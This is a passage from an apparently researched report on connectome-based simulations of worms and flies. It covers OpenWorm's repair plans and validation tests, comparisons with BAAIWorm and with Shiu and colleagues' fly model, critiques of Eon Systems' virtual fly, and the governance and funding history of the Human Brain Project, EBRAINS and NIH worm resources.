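### The proposed repair

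In response to the audit, OpenWorm added an "integration contract" to every design document. The contract lists the inputs and outputs of the part the document describes, the settings it uses, the parts it depends on and a test of the connection. A maintainer who changes an output must also update the documents of the parts that read it.

The draft *Simulation Stack Architecture* adds several technical measures:

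- A file called `versions.lock` would record the exact version of every component, and the integration maintainer would update all the entries together at each release.
- A single configuration file would replace the settings buried in the script, and would let users switch parts on and off.
- The container would be built in stages, so that a change to one part takes about five minutes to rebuild instead of 20.
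- Every proposed change would have to pass a quick test in under five minutes.

The quick test runs 10 milliseconds of simulation without video and checks that the programs start, exchange data and produce output files, but not whether the results are scientifically accurate. A second test, limited to two hours, would compare the results with measurements from real worms before a change enters the main version.

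OpenWorm considered moving everything into one repository but decided against it because the parts have different maintainers and release schedules. It had already stopped using a git feature that links repositories together, which is notorious for confusing contributors.

These measures are sensible and mostly standard in commercial software, but the time limits look optimistic. At today's speed, simulating 10 milliseconds takes nearly seven minutes, so the quick test meets its limit only if leaving out the video saves enough time. The longer test needs about five simulated seconds, which would take around 55 hours. Getting the graphics processor to work would cut that to five or six hours, still well over the two-hour limit. The project also plans a much simpler two-dimensional body that runs in seconds, to screen changes before they are run in Sibernetic, but the roadmap lists its script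 as missing.

The roadmap set targets of mid-June 2026 for the container and automated tests, and September 2026 for replacing the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes. It marks neither as achieved and still labels the June phase "Proposed". OpenWorm's repository list shows updates to Sibernetic, the main stack and the documentation in the last days of May. But the exact-version file was still a draft task when OpenWorm wrote up the work, and the latest combined release in its March 2026 project list is 0.9.7, from July 2025.

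The roadmap's estimates for the five parts of the June phase add up to about 133 hours, less than a month of full-time work. Some of the faults this phase would fix have been on the project's public list since 2021.

### What a small team did instead

*The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a researcher who has worked with worms, lists attempts to simulate this worm at the University of Oregon around 1997 and at Sony around 1998, well before OpenWorm. The most relevant recent attempt is BAAIWorm, which a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published in 2024. The team simulated fewer neurons in more detail and connected brain, body and surroundings in a loop.

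| | OpenWorm's current stack | BAAIWorm |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | All 302, identical | 136, with individual shapes |
| Synapse strengths | One value for all chemical synapses | Fitted to recorded brain activity |
| Body | About 100,000 particles, including internal liquid | Mesh of 984 points, no internal liquid |
| Surrounding liquid | Simulated | Approximated as thrust and drag on the skin |
| Signals from the surroundings to the neurons | No | Yes |

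BAAIWorm's body runs in real time, at 30 frames a second. OpenWorm's stack runs about 40,000 times slower than real time, although it simulates the liquid in much more detail. BAAIWorm's small team probably also found it easier to connect the models, since it controlled both sides of each connection and could change them together.

The essay criticizes BAAIWorm's simulated worm for only zigzagging forward and not learning. OpenWorm's worm does not learn either, but given suitable muscle signals, its Sibernetic body model has reproduced crawling, swimming and sharp turns at speeds and frequencies close to those of real worms. OpenWorm also models the whole nervous system, though crudely, and offers more than 30 wiring datasets. Its parts are also useful separately. c302 had a new release in December 2025, while the combined stack had none listed after July.

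Small teams are also joining datasets. *CeDNe* (Moza and Zhang, 2025), a paper by two Harvard researchers, presents an open framework that links the worm's anatomical, molecular and imaging data and simulates its neural activity.

BAAIWorm's code is open, and OpenWorm's roadmap and design documents propose using its ion channels, neuron shapes and method of fitting synapses. Palyanov and Khayrulin also want a fast body simulation like BAAIWorm's as an alternative to Sibernetic, and suggest BAAIWorm's code as a starting point. OpenWorm would then have to keep two body simulations working with the same muscle file.

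## How simulations are tested against the living animal

To choose between two body simulations, OpenWorm would need a way to tell which is closer to a real worm. Its contributors took up this problem early, and *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, 2016) describes how they adapted the automatic tests that software companies use.

### Four kinds of test

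A software test runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the output. OpenWorm has four kinds.

Verification tests, which are common in all kinds of software, check that the code does what its programmer intended. One saves a neuron to the project's database as an "interneuron", reads it back and checks that the type hasn't changed.

Data integrity tests require each fact in the database to have a source. They also open the link to the paper and fail if the page doesn't load.

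Biological integrity tests compare the stored facts with known numbers about the animal. One checks that the worm has exactly 302 neurons, and another that the neuron AVAL has 90 chemical synapses.

Validation tests run a simulation and compare its output with measurements from real animals, such as the current through an ion channel.

In 2016 the tests ran automatically whenever someone submitted a change, and the project rejected changes that failed. The tests covered about 73% of the functions in the database package. Contributors often wrote a test before anyone had collected the data for it and marked it to be skipped until the data was available.

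Sarma and colleagues warn that an overly specific test can block good contributions. The neuron count test could become an example, because if the recent counts of 300 are right, it will reject a correction to the database.

### How SciUnit produces a score

Checking whether the database lists 302 neurons for the worm gives a yes-or-no answer, but a simulated current never matches a measured one exactly. A validation test therefore needs a measure of the difference and a limit on how much is acceptable. OpenWorm used a Python package called SciUnit for this.

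The published example tests a simulated calcium channel, EGL-19. Patch-clamp recordings give a current-voltage curve, the peak current at each voltage. The test loads such a curve from a published graph, applies the same voltages to the simulated channel and records its currents. A function called `judge` then reduces the difference between the two curves to a single number. Sarma and colleagues suggest the area between them:

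D = ∫ |I_sim(V) − I_real(V)| dV

The channel passes if D is small enough. In the example it failed, and SciUnit plotted both curves to show the developers where they diverged. The channel is labelled `ca_boyle` in the code, and a calcium channel with that name is still one of the four that all of OpenWorm's simulated neurons share, though its settings may have changed since.

SciUnit also keeps the test separate from the simulation. The test uses only a few standard commands, such as "run" and "get membrane potential", so it works on any simulation that accepts them. The same test could apply to OpenWorm's neurons and BAAIWorm's. This separation is also useful in evaluation suites for AI models.

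### Single cells, the whole network and behaviour

OpenWorm's design document on validation, *DD010* (2026), sets out three tiers of tests, for single cells, whole-network activity and behaviour, because a simulation can pass its channel tests and still crawl badly. A fourth, advisory tier covers interventions, in which researchers destroy, silence or stimulate part of the animal.

| Tier | Real data | Main pass mark | Blocks a change? |
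|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | Recordings from individual neurons | Varies, e.g. resting voltage within 5 millivolts | No |
| Whole-network activity | Randi and colleagues' worm measurements | Correlation above 0.5 | Yes |
| Behaviour | Tracking of thousands of worms | Five measures of movement within 15% | Yes |
| Interventions | Published experiments | Right direction of effect in 70% of cases | Not yet |

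Only about seven of the worm's 128 classes of neuron have recordings good enough for the single-cell tests. For the others, OpenWorm plans to use data on which genes each class has switched on. If a neuron barely uses the gene for a channel, that channel should carry less than 1% of the simulated neuron's current. This test would catch gross mistakes, but gene activity is an imperfect guide to how many working channels a cell has. That is one reason failing the test does not block a change.

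For the network tier, the program simulates 60 seconds of activity without any stimulus and calculates how strongly each pair of neurons, i and j, rises and falls together. This gives a table of 302 by 302 correlations, cᵢⱼ. The score is the correlation between that table and the table from real worms:

r = corr(cᵢⱼ simulated, cᵢⱼ real), taken over all pairs

OpenWorm describes the real table as correlations among all 302 neurons in undisturbed worms, but the function it plans to call returns Randi and colleagues' signal atlas. That atlas records responses to stimulation and covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, only about a quarter of those possible. A correlation is the same in both directions, whereas a signal may pass from neuron A to neuron B and not back. OpenWorm needs to resolve this mismatch before anyone can interpret the score.

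A second network test uses a mutant worm, unc-31, which has working synapses but cannot release neuropeptides, the slower chemical signals that travel outside synapses. Subtracting the mutant's table from the normal worm's isolates what neuropeptides contribute. OpenWorm still has to add neuropeptides to its simulation. It would then run the simulation with and without them, do the same subtraction, and require a correlation of at least 0.3 between the simulated and measured differences. The test is clever because tuning a simulation only to match normal worms would not necessarily make it pass.

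### What the thresholds amount to

OpenWorm's roadmap has a milestone for giving the neurons their own distinct properties. To reach it, the network correlation must improve by a fifth, for example from 0.30 to 0.36. The same phase of the roadmap activates the rule that blocks any change scoring below 0.50. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other explains:

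| Correlation | Variance explained | Role in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | Example starting point |
| 0.36 | 13% | Milestone reached |
| 0.50 | 25% | Minimum for accepting a change |

If the rule is taken literally, a contributor could reach the milestone and then be unable to merge the work. OpenWorm's *How We Know It's Working*, a plain-language guide to the tests, instead describes the rule as a ban on changes that lower the score. That version is compatible with the milestone and makes more sense for a project that starts well below 0.50. The starting value of 0.30 is only an illustration, and the script to calculate the real one is still on the list of things to create.

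OpenWorm defends its passing correlation of 0.50 on the grounds that separate recordings of real worms correlate with each other at only 0.6 to 0.8, so a simulation at 0.50 is approaching the limit of the data. The gap is larger when measured by the share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation. A simulation that just passes explains 25% of the variation, while a second recording explains 36% to 64%, so the simulation captures roughly 40% to 70% of what another recording would.

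The 15% tolerance for movement comes from the variation among real worms, which is typically 15% to 25% for measures such as speed. If four measures varied independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%, only about one real worm in eleven would fall within 15% of the average on all four. In reality more worms would pass, because speed depends on frequency and wavelength. The simulated worm still has to be more typical than many real ones, which seems fair if it is supposed to represent the species.

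Nobody can recheck the roadmap's claim of a match within 15%, because the software for doing so doesn't work with Python 3.12. The software last changed in January 2020, and the roadmap lists it as broken. OpenWorm estimates that reviving it would take 33 hours. Its design document requires every proposed change to pass validation, but marks all seven planned test scripts as "to be created". According to the same document, contributors currently run validation by hand before major releases.

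The document's advice on how to do the work is better than the state of its software. Contributors must write down what they expect before running anything, then measure the reference, then fix the pass mark, and only after that look at the new program's output. When they were rewriting the body simulation for Apple's Metal, they calculated that one small test scene should oscillate with a period of 0.36 milliseconds. The original program gave 0.725. If they had skipped that measurement, they would have tuned the new version to the wrong target. (Matching an older program is verification, though, since no worm is involved.)

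### What the fly's wiring predicted

Fly researchers have done much more of this testing and published the results. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire's map. Every simulated neuron has the same constants, taken from earlier fly research. Each rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45.

The modelers adjusted one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse. They set it at 0.275 millivolts so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Because they tuned the simulation to produce this response, the fact that simulated sugar activates MN9 does not test the model. The tests are whether it correctly predicts which other neurons take part and what happens in circuits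 that they did not use for tuning.

As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 responded to sugar in every run with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. They apparently did not retune the synapse strength for each shuffled version, which favours the real wiring somewhat, but the gap is very large.

The largest experiment tested 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The researchers bred flies in which light activates one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

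| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right about 101 of 106 neuron types, or 95%. But most of the types don't affect the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The simulation's positive predictions are more informative. Ten of the eleven were correct, and they included ten of the fourteen types that do affect the proboscis.

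Across all experiments, Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with results from real flies and found 91% of them consistent. Without the 106-type screen, the figure is 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58. Most of the predictions were yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to a taste or whether silencing it weakens a response. The percentages do not measure how closely the simulation reproduces firing rates, which the researchers consider unlikely to be accurate, or movements, which it did not produce.

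Some of the 164 results were already known, but the most convincing ones were new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

The simulation also predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons on the antenna would strongly activate a particular grooming neuron, and recordings confirmed this. The wiring alone might suggest that both groups would activate it, since the first makes 103 synapses onto the grooming neuron and the second makes 78. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's signal, a possible explanation that nobody had tested at the time.

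### The virtual fly

On 8 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had connected this simulation to a virtual body. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

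The 91% presumably comes from the 2024 study, which reported the same share of correct predictions. If so, it doesn't measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves, because the 2024 simulation had no body. An article on the website Human Progress about the demonstration gives 95% for the bodiless simulation, which fits the 101 out of 106 in the screen.

Two days later Eon Systems published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual body, which other researchers built, has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain simulation, the simulation calculates the response, and a few of its neurons send commands to the body.

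FlyWire's map stops at the brain, so it has no wiring for the nerve cord that controls the legs. Eon instead used existing walking controllers that had been trained with machine learning to imitate real flies. The engineers chose by hand which neurons would issue each command and how strongly. They used two neurons for turning, one for walking speed, and a few others, while a real fly has over 1,000 neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord. They also added a separate simulation of the visual system, but call its effect somewhat "decorative" because it hardly changes what the fly does. Hunger and learning are largely missing.

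Eon Systems compares this approach to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That's a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means the engineers supplied the mechanism that turns control signals into movement and connected the signals to it.

Several neuroscientists objected. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus argues that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to rule this out. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says the missing control is to repeat the exercise with a randomly wired brain. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied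 model.

The worm-brained fly that Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues built illustrates the objection. They connected 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random and left the worm's wiring untrained. Only the network driving the legs learned, so they argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, but they did not test this. The paper's reviewers also asked for that control, and one pointed out that a worm's nervous system already produces rhythms, which might help with walking.

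Eon says that trained controllers produce its simulated fly's leg movements, while the brain simulation influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats. The realistic walk is therefore not evidence that the brain simulation is accurate, but the fly's ability to find food might be. Eon could test this by shuffling the wiring of the simulated brain, as Shiu's team did in 2024, and leaving everything else unchanged. If the fly still found the food, the connectome would explain little of its success. Eon's technical account does not report such a test. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* uses a network structured like the fly connectome to make a virtual fly walk and turn, and the same control would be useful there.

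### Same behaviour, different mechanism

The Hiroshima team used machine learning to fit a worm's connection strengths, but could not tell which set of strengths a real worm has, because different sets can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two neurons, A and B, always fire together and act on a muscle with strengths a and b. An observer sees only the total force, a + b. If the real animal produces a force of 6, the pairs (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) all match its behaviour, but at most one of them is right.

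A whole nervous system has many thousands of connection strengths, and the more of them a training program can adjust, the weaker the evidence that a simulation is correct when it matches the living animal. OpenWorm says it tests at several levels for this reason. A simulated worm may crawl correctly only because errors in its neurons happen to cancel out, and after the next change to the code they may no longer do so.

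Researchers usually tell such candidates apart by intervening. If the experimenter silences neuron A, the three candidates predict forces of 1, 3 and 5, so one measurement on a real animal eliminates at least two of them. But if A acts on the muscle both directly and through a third neuron, silencing A removes both routes, and separating them takes another experiment.

OpenWorm plans a standard set of six interventions, including destroying a pair of neurons that real worms need for crawling backwards. The planned set would be a weak test. Getting the direction of the effect right in 70% of cases means getting at least five of the six right, which random guessing between two directions would achieve 11% of the time. Several of the expected effects are also forms of impaired movement, which almost any damage to a simulation might cause. For two of the interventions, removing the neurons' branches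 and shuffling the positions of their synapses, the expected results come from BAAIWorm, so OpenWorm would be comparing one simulation with another.

### What the fly experiments could and could not settle

Shiu and colleagues reported results for many interventions and reran the simulation under different assumptions, so their work shows how well the reply holds up.

Interventions revealed mistakes that comparing normal behaviour would have missed. When the researchers activated a cell type called Phantom in real flies, the proboscis extended, but activating it in the simulation had no effect. Phantom is inhibitory, and every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. In a real fly, it may inhibit another inhibitory neuron that otherwise suppresses the feeding circuit.

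The simulation also missed a cell type called Usnea, which flies need to respond to sugar. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing the cell. Usnea therefore probably relies on neuropeptide signals, which the wiring map doesn't contain.

The researchers also used interventions to rule out an alternative assumption about the neurotransmitter glutamate, which can excite or inhibit fly neurons. The simulation treats it as always inhibitory. When the researchers made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%.

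Changing the strengths of the connections had little effect on the simulation's accuracy. The researchers made every synapse 30% weaker or 30% stronger, and separately weakened or strengthened inhibition by 50%. All four versions still got between 85% and 89% of the predictions right, compared with 91% for the original. This shows that the simulation is robust, as the researchers say, but also that the experiments barely distinguish these five versions. When the researchers changed the synapse strength, they also adjusted the sensory stimulation to compensate, so one change offset the other, as with a and b in the small example.

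So the interventions considerably narrowed down which neurons matter and whether they excite or inhibit, but did much less to narrow down how strongly they act. Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University reaches a similar view from recordings of the fly's visual system. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, he calls connectome-based simulations a "sketch" that becomes unreliable at the level of single cell types. The neuroscientist Eve Marder adds that the fly maps lack electrical synapses, which can provide parallel routes for a signal. A neuron that looks indispensable in the simulation might therefore be bypassed in the living fly.

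Researchers could test the brain simulation in Eon's virtual fly by silencing neurons upstream of the one that commands grooming, where the connectome determines the signal's route, and comparing the result with real flies. Silencing the command neuron itself would stop the grooming, but only because the engineers connected that neuron to the grooming controller.

Researchers can also use interventions to build a simulation. Cowley silenced sets of neurons in courting male flies, recorded how their behaviour changed, and trained a network model of the visual system on the results. An experiment used for training can't also serve as an independent test, so he needed other evidence. The Transmitter reports that the connectome FlyWire later released confirmed some of his network's predictions.

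## Who decides and who pays in large brain projects

Repairing OpenWorm's broken validation software would probably cost little. The Human Brain Project had hundreds of millions of euros, and its scientists spent much of the first two years fighting over who should control the money.

### How Europe came to fund a simulated brain

In 2009 the European Commission's digital directorate began planning a competition for "flagship" research projects, worth about €1 billion each. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* attributes the competition largely to fears that European industry was falling behind in computing. That same year Markram told a TED audience that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, which suited officials who wanted a project as exciting as a Moon landing. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told the magazine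 that people in meetings kept asking for more exciting proposals, and that scientists soon began repeating the inflated promises themselves.

A jury of 25 experts chose two winners from six finalists in January 2013. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, saying this protected them from personal and professional repercussions.

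Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the first phase of the Human Brain Project, recalls in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) that most participants thought from the start that nobody would achieve its headline goal of simulating a whole human brain in ten years. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explained that they had joined because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again, and because they trusted the participants to work out the details together.

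### Who divided the money and who could object

EPFL coordinated the project, and Markram and two other scientists formed its executive committee. According to Scientific American, mediators who later examined the project found that these three also controlled the board of directors, and therefore how money was distributed among 112 institutions. Several board members' own projects benefited from the board's funding decisions. Markram was a member of all the advisory boards and also reported to them.

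Scientists outside the project had no vote, but they had some leverage. The Commission planned to pay only about half of the €1 billion. The rest was supposed to come from "partnering projects". To join, scientists had to win grants from national or regional agencies and then get approval from the Human Brain Project's leaders. Frégnac and Laurent asked why anyone would want to join on those terms. If enough people refused, the project would lose much of its expected money and data.

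In spring 2014 the executive committee proposed a second phase without the cognitive neuroscience programme, which studied functions such as memory and perception. Eighteen laboratories would have to leave. The neuroscientists Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget coordinated a protest letter, the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, dated 7 July 2014. The signatories asked for a transparent review of the project's science and management. If the review could not fix the problems, they wanted the Commission to redirect the money to broader neuroscience research, preferably as grants to individual investigators. If the Commission refused that too, they would boycott the partnering projects and urge colleagues to do the same.

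More than 150 scientists signed at first. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) counted over 500 signatures three days later, and the total eventually passed 800.

In September 2014 the Human Brain Project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. All but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. On 26 February 2015, shortly before the mediators' report came out, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*. A governing board of 22 members replaced it. The Commission also published its own review, by another secret panel, which criticized the governance more mildly but still required changes.

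The mediators wanted the project to pursue fewer activities, with concrete goals it could reach in the time available. They also wanted it to restore cognitive neuroscience and reserve part of the budget for open calls to outsiders. The project accepted the mediators' report in full, and Ebell announced that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. But Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that critics were still waiting that September to see what would change in practice.

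The competition's other winner, the Graphene Flagship, which develops uses for a very thin form of carbon, had the same funder and a similar budget but avoided a revolt. Two differences could explain this, so the comparison doesn't show that concentrated power caused the revolt. The Graphene Flagship put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board, and it had a much easier goal, since its members only had to find commercial uses for a known material.

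The American BRAIN Initiative is a closer comparison. Neuroscientists were sceptical of it too, so the US government put it on hold while 15 experts spent a year defining it, partly in public workshops. They chose to develop tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, with many teams competing for grants. This gave neuroscientists a say before anyone had divided the money. It also dropped the single grand promise, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of good governance from those of a sensible goal either.

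### From simulating a brain to building infrastructure

In 2016 the Human Brain Project opened six online platforms for work such as brain simulation, high-performance computing and neurorobotics (connecting simulated brains to robots). Katrin Amunts, its scientific director, told Scientific American that the platforms were "rather independent" at first. The teams put much of their effort into connecting them only in the project's last three years, when they combined them into EBRAINS and developed shared data standards. Even in 2023, Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist on the project's board, said neurorobotics had "zero link" to the more clinical work. OpenWorm had the same trouble connecting its parts, on a tiny fraction of the budget.

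The last EU grant of €150 million paid for three science programmes and three infrastructure programmes. Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase* (2020) reported that a new non-profit association was by then about to take over coordination from EPFL. Andreas Mortensen, who had just stepped down as head of the project, said it had been clear from the start that one institution could not run it alone. Agreeing on a legal form had taken some time.

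By 2023 the project had given up its original goal in principle as well as in practice. Frégnac quotes a paper in which its own scientists call a full replica of the brain unachievable and of no clear practical use.

### What Europe promised and what it paid

According to the open letter, the Commission was to provide about €50 million a year and partnering projects another €50 million. Over ten years, the planned funding and the actual income compare as follows.

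| Source | Planned | Received | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | about €500 million | €406 million | 81% |
| Partners and other sources | about €500 million | €201 million | 40% |
| Total | about €1 billion | €607 million | 61% |

Partners accounted for three-quarters of the shortfall. The boycott may have contributed, but national agencies had their own doubts. Research Professional News reported that the mediators had warned of reluctant national agencies and reduced EU funding while the project's scientific goals were widening.

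Some official accounts describe the whole €607 million as EU funding. The Human Brain Project's own brochure notes that the figure includes partner contributions.

### Two verdicts

The European Commission asked five outside experts to assess the full ten years of the Human Brain Project. Their assessment, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), was very favourable. They credit the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields, and single out its brain atlas, brain-inspired computer hardware and simulations of individual patients' brains. They count over 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 spin-off companies.

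Their best evidence is the use of EBRAINS. At the end of the project, EBRAINS had about 2,120 contributors and 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions, and more than 1,000 datasets. About 1,500 people a month used the brain atlas in 2024. The project also exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, though it had set those targets itself.

These numbers are good evidence that the project built something people use, but weaker evidence that it was the best use of €607 million, because the panel did not compare it with what ordinary grants might have achieved for the same money. Some of the medical benefits were also still unproven when the panel wrote. A French trial testing whether simulations of patients' brains improve epilepsy surgery had not yet reported its results.

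Pipa and colleagues concede that nobody yet fully understands the human brain, and that the early conflict still divides the field.

Frégnac judges the project by its original ambition, a new understanding of how the brain works across all its scales, and finds the results disappointing. He praises much of the individual science. His most useful criticisms are about management:

- The project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start. Its planned administrative share of 7–8%, or €70–80 million, equalled the entire budget for theoretical neuroscience.
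- Although the project lasted ten years, its employment contracts were shorter on average than those on regular research grants. Some French institutions limited postdoctoral researchers to two years so that they would not have to make them permanent.
- The Commission often changed its reviewers between phases, and the objectives changed too, so nobody could track progress against one standard.

Frégnac admits that the real administrative costs are hard to establish. He also says he did not use the project's platforms, which makes him a poor judge of their usefulness. But his point about reviewers also weakens the official assessment, since a project can meet its goals more easily if it keeps revising them. The panel is probably right about the infrastructure, and Frégnac is right that the project did not achieve the goals that won it funding.

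### What the online forum shows about collaboration

One small part of the project, a public forum where anyone could ask or answer questions, got a more careful evaluation. For *Collaborating neuroscience online*, Kreyer and Wang (2022) collected the forum's posts from July 2015 to March 2021 and linked them to what they could find out about the users.

They reported in The Conversation that threads on the forum received 3.7 replies on average, compared with 1.47 per question on Stack Overflow, a popular site for programmers. This doesn't necessarily mean the forum worked better, because a confusing question can also produce a long thread.

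The researchers therefore also measured how long questions took to solve. They used a Cox proportional hazards analysis, which handles questions that are still open when the data end. It assumes that

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h(t) is the rate at which questions still open at time t get solved, and h₀(t) is the baseline rate. Each x describes a feature of the thread, such as whether the question is about programming. A positive β means that threads with that feature get solved faster.

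Programming questions in the project's core areas drew more discussion and were solved faster. Threads where administrators helped were also solved faster. Threads with users from several countries were livelier but took longer to solve. How people interacted did not differ significantly by gender, seniority or project membership.

The last result is encouraging for a forum that was meant to bring in outsiders. But the study measured help with mostly technical problems, not whether people who met on the forum later did research together. Frégnac says he knows of no independent study of how the project's research networks changed over its ten years.

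### How EBRAINS makes decisions now

EBRAINS AISBL, a non-profit association based in Brussels, manages the infrastructure alongside the national nodes. The current EU grant pays for a separate project, EBRAINS 2.0, which has more than 50 partners and associated partners. The *Handbook on EBRAINS Good Governance* (Grasenick, Kämpfer and Anderson, 2025) sets out the rules for that project. It describes the association and the nodes as independent of each other, though a decision in one can affect the rest.

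The highest authority in EBRAINS 2.0 is the General Assembly, where each partner has one representative. It decides on the project's content, finances and intellectual property, and meets at least twice a year. The heads of the eight work packages (the project's main divisions) form a Leadership Board, which handles daily management. The Board meets about twice a month and proposes how to divide the budget, but the General Assembly decides. The same person cannot chair both bodies.

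Many of the other rules seem to have been written in response to the mediators of 2015. Scientific and ethical advisers may not take part in the project or receive money from it. Advisers and members of the Leadership Board declare their interests every year, and anyone can ask to see the declarations. Disputes over matters such as authorship or workload go first to a colleague acting as mediator, then to a panel with an external mediator, and in severe cases to lawyers or outside authorities.

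Power still overlaps quite a lot, though, because four of the five members of the association's management board also lead work packages in EBRAINS 2.0. One of them, Amunts, is joint chief executive of the association and, as head of the coordination work package, chairs the General Assembly by default. Grasenick and colleagues attribute the overlap to history and say it requires careful handling. The partners can outvote these people, whereas the 112 institutions of 2014 could not easily outvote Markram's committee. But the partners' representatives meet only twice a year, while the board meets twice a month, so they will probably accept most of what it proposes.

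The funding is much less secure than the rules. In March 2023 the European Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the call in June after negotiations, and the new grant runs from January 2024 to the end of December 2026. The grant provides just under €13 million a year, about a fifth of the Human Brain Project's average annual income.

### Three other ways of paying

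The Blue Brain Project depended on one government. Switzerland spent about 300 million francs on it over 20 years, or 15 million a year, under the supervision of the ETH Board, which oversees the country's federal institutes of technology. Markram directed it throughout. This arrangement gave his team a stability that the Human Brain Project never had, but it left the project without another funder when the state money ended in December 2024. The Open Brain Institute, the non-profit foundation that took over its tools, offers virtual laboratories where researchers can build and simulate brains. EPFL does not name a funder for the institute in its account of the handover.

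OpenWorm has relied on small, irregular funding. According to OpenWorm's history, the project raised $121,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in May 2014. Amazon donated computing credits the following year, and Google's summer programme for student programmers has sponsored several contributors. On 1 May 2026 the project announced its largest single gift, John White's share of the Wiley Prize. White, who led the mapping of the worm's wiring, had won the prize jointly with three other scientists. Larson (2026), in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, does not give the amount.

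OpenWorm will spend White's gift on newer wiring data for its online worm viewer and on travel awards for students who present related work at conferences. Neither use fills the vacant post of integration maintainer. The 133 hours in the roadmap's June phase would cost about $13,000 at $100 an hour, roughly a ninth of what the Kickstarter campaign raised. OpenWorm could probably raise that much again, but one-off gifts are a poor way to pay someone who must keep the parts working together year after year.

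The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has taken a third approach, supporting three shared resources for worm research for decades. In *From nematode to Nobel*, Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues (2025) describe how these resources work and argue for continued support. Some of them run the resources and others used them in Nobel Prize-winning research, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their figures are impressive.

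The oldest is the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, a stock centre that keeps more than 27,000 worm strains and posts them to laboratories and schools. It began in 1979 with a contract from the National Institute on Aging, part of the NIH, and received 15 requests in its first year. It now fills about 30,000 a year with four full-time and two part-time staff. It has moved from one university to another and outlasted two directors. It stores frozen copies of the strains in two buildings in Minnesota, with a full backup set in Colorado.

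The centre also saves laboratories the work of sending out their worm strains themselves. The laboratory run by the Nobel laureate Robert Horvitz has contributed 917 strains, which other researchers have requested more than 40,000 times.

WormBase, founded in 2000, holds the worm's genome and what scientists have learned about its genes. Its curators must keep revising it, because even the list of genes changes from one release to the next. To save money, WormBase now shares software with databases for yeast, flies, mice, zebrafish and rats through the Alliance of Genome Resources, but each community still curates its own data. WormAtlas, started in 1998, covers anatomy and had 67,000 users in the past year. The NIH still supported all three resources when Ambros and colleagues wrote in November 2025.

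### What outlived its first grant

The size of the first grant is a poor guide to whether shared infrastructure for worms or for alignment research will last. Six people run the worm stock centre, while the €607 million Human Brain Project did not produce a simulated human brain.

A better explanation is that many laboratories must need the resource for their everyday work, and a funder must be willing to pay for maintenance even when that maintenance produces no discovery of its own.

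| Resource | Regular outside use | Funder for maintenance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock centre, WormBase, WormAtlas | Heavy | NIH | Running for 25 to 47 years |
| EBRAINS | Thousands of returning users | EU, until the end of 2026 | Won a second grant after a rejection |
| Human Brain Project's simulation of a whole brain | None, since nobody finished it | None | Abandoned |
| Blue Brain | Unclear | Swiss government, until 2024 | Closed, with its tools passed to a foundation |
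| OpenWorm's combined simulation | Little | None | Still online, with many faults |
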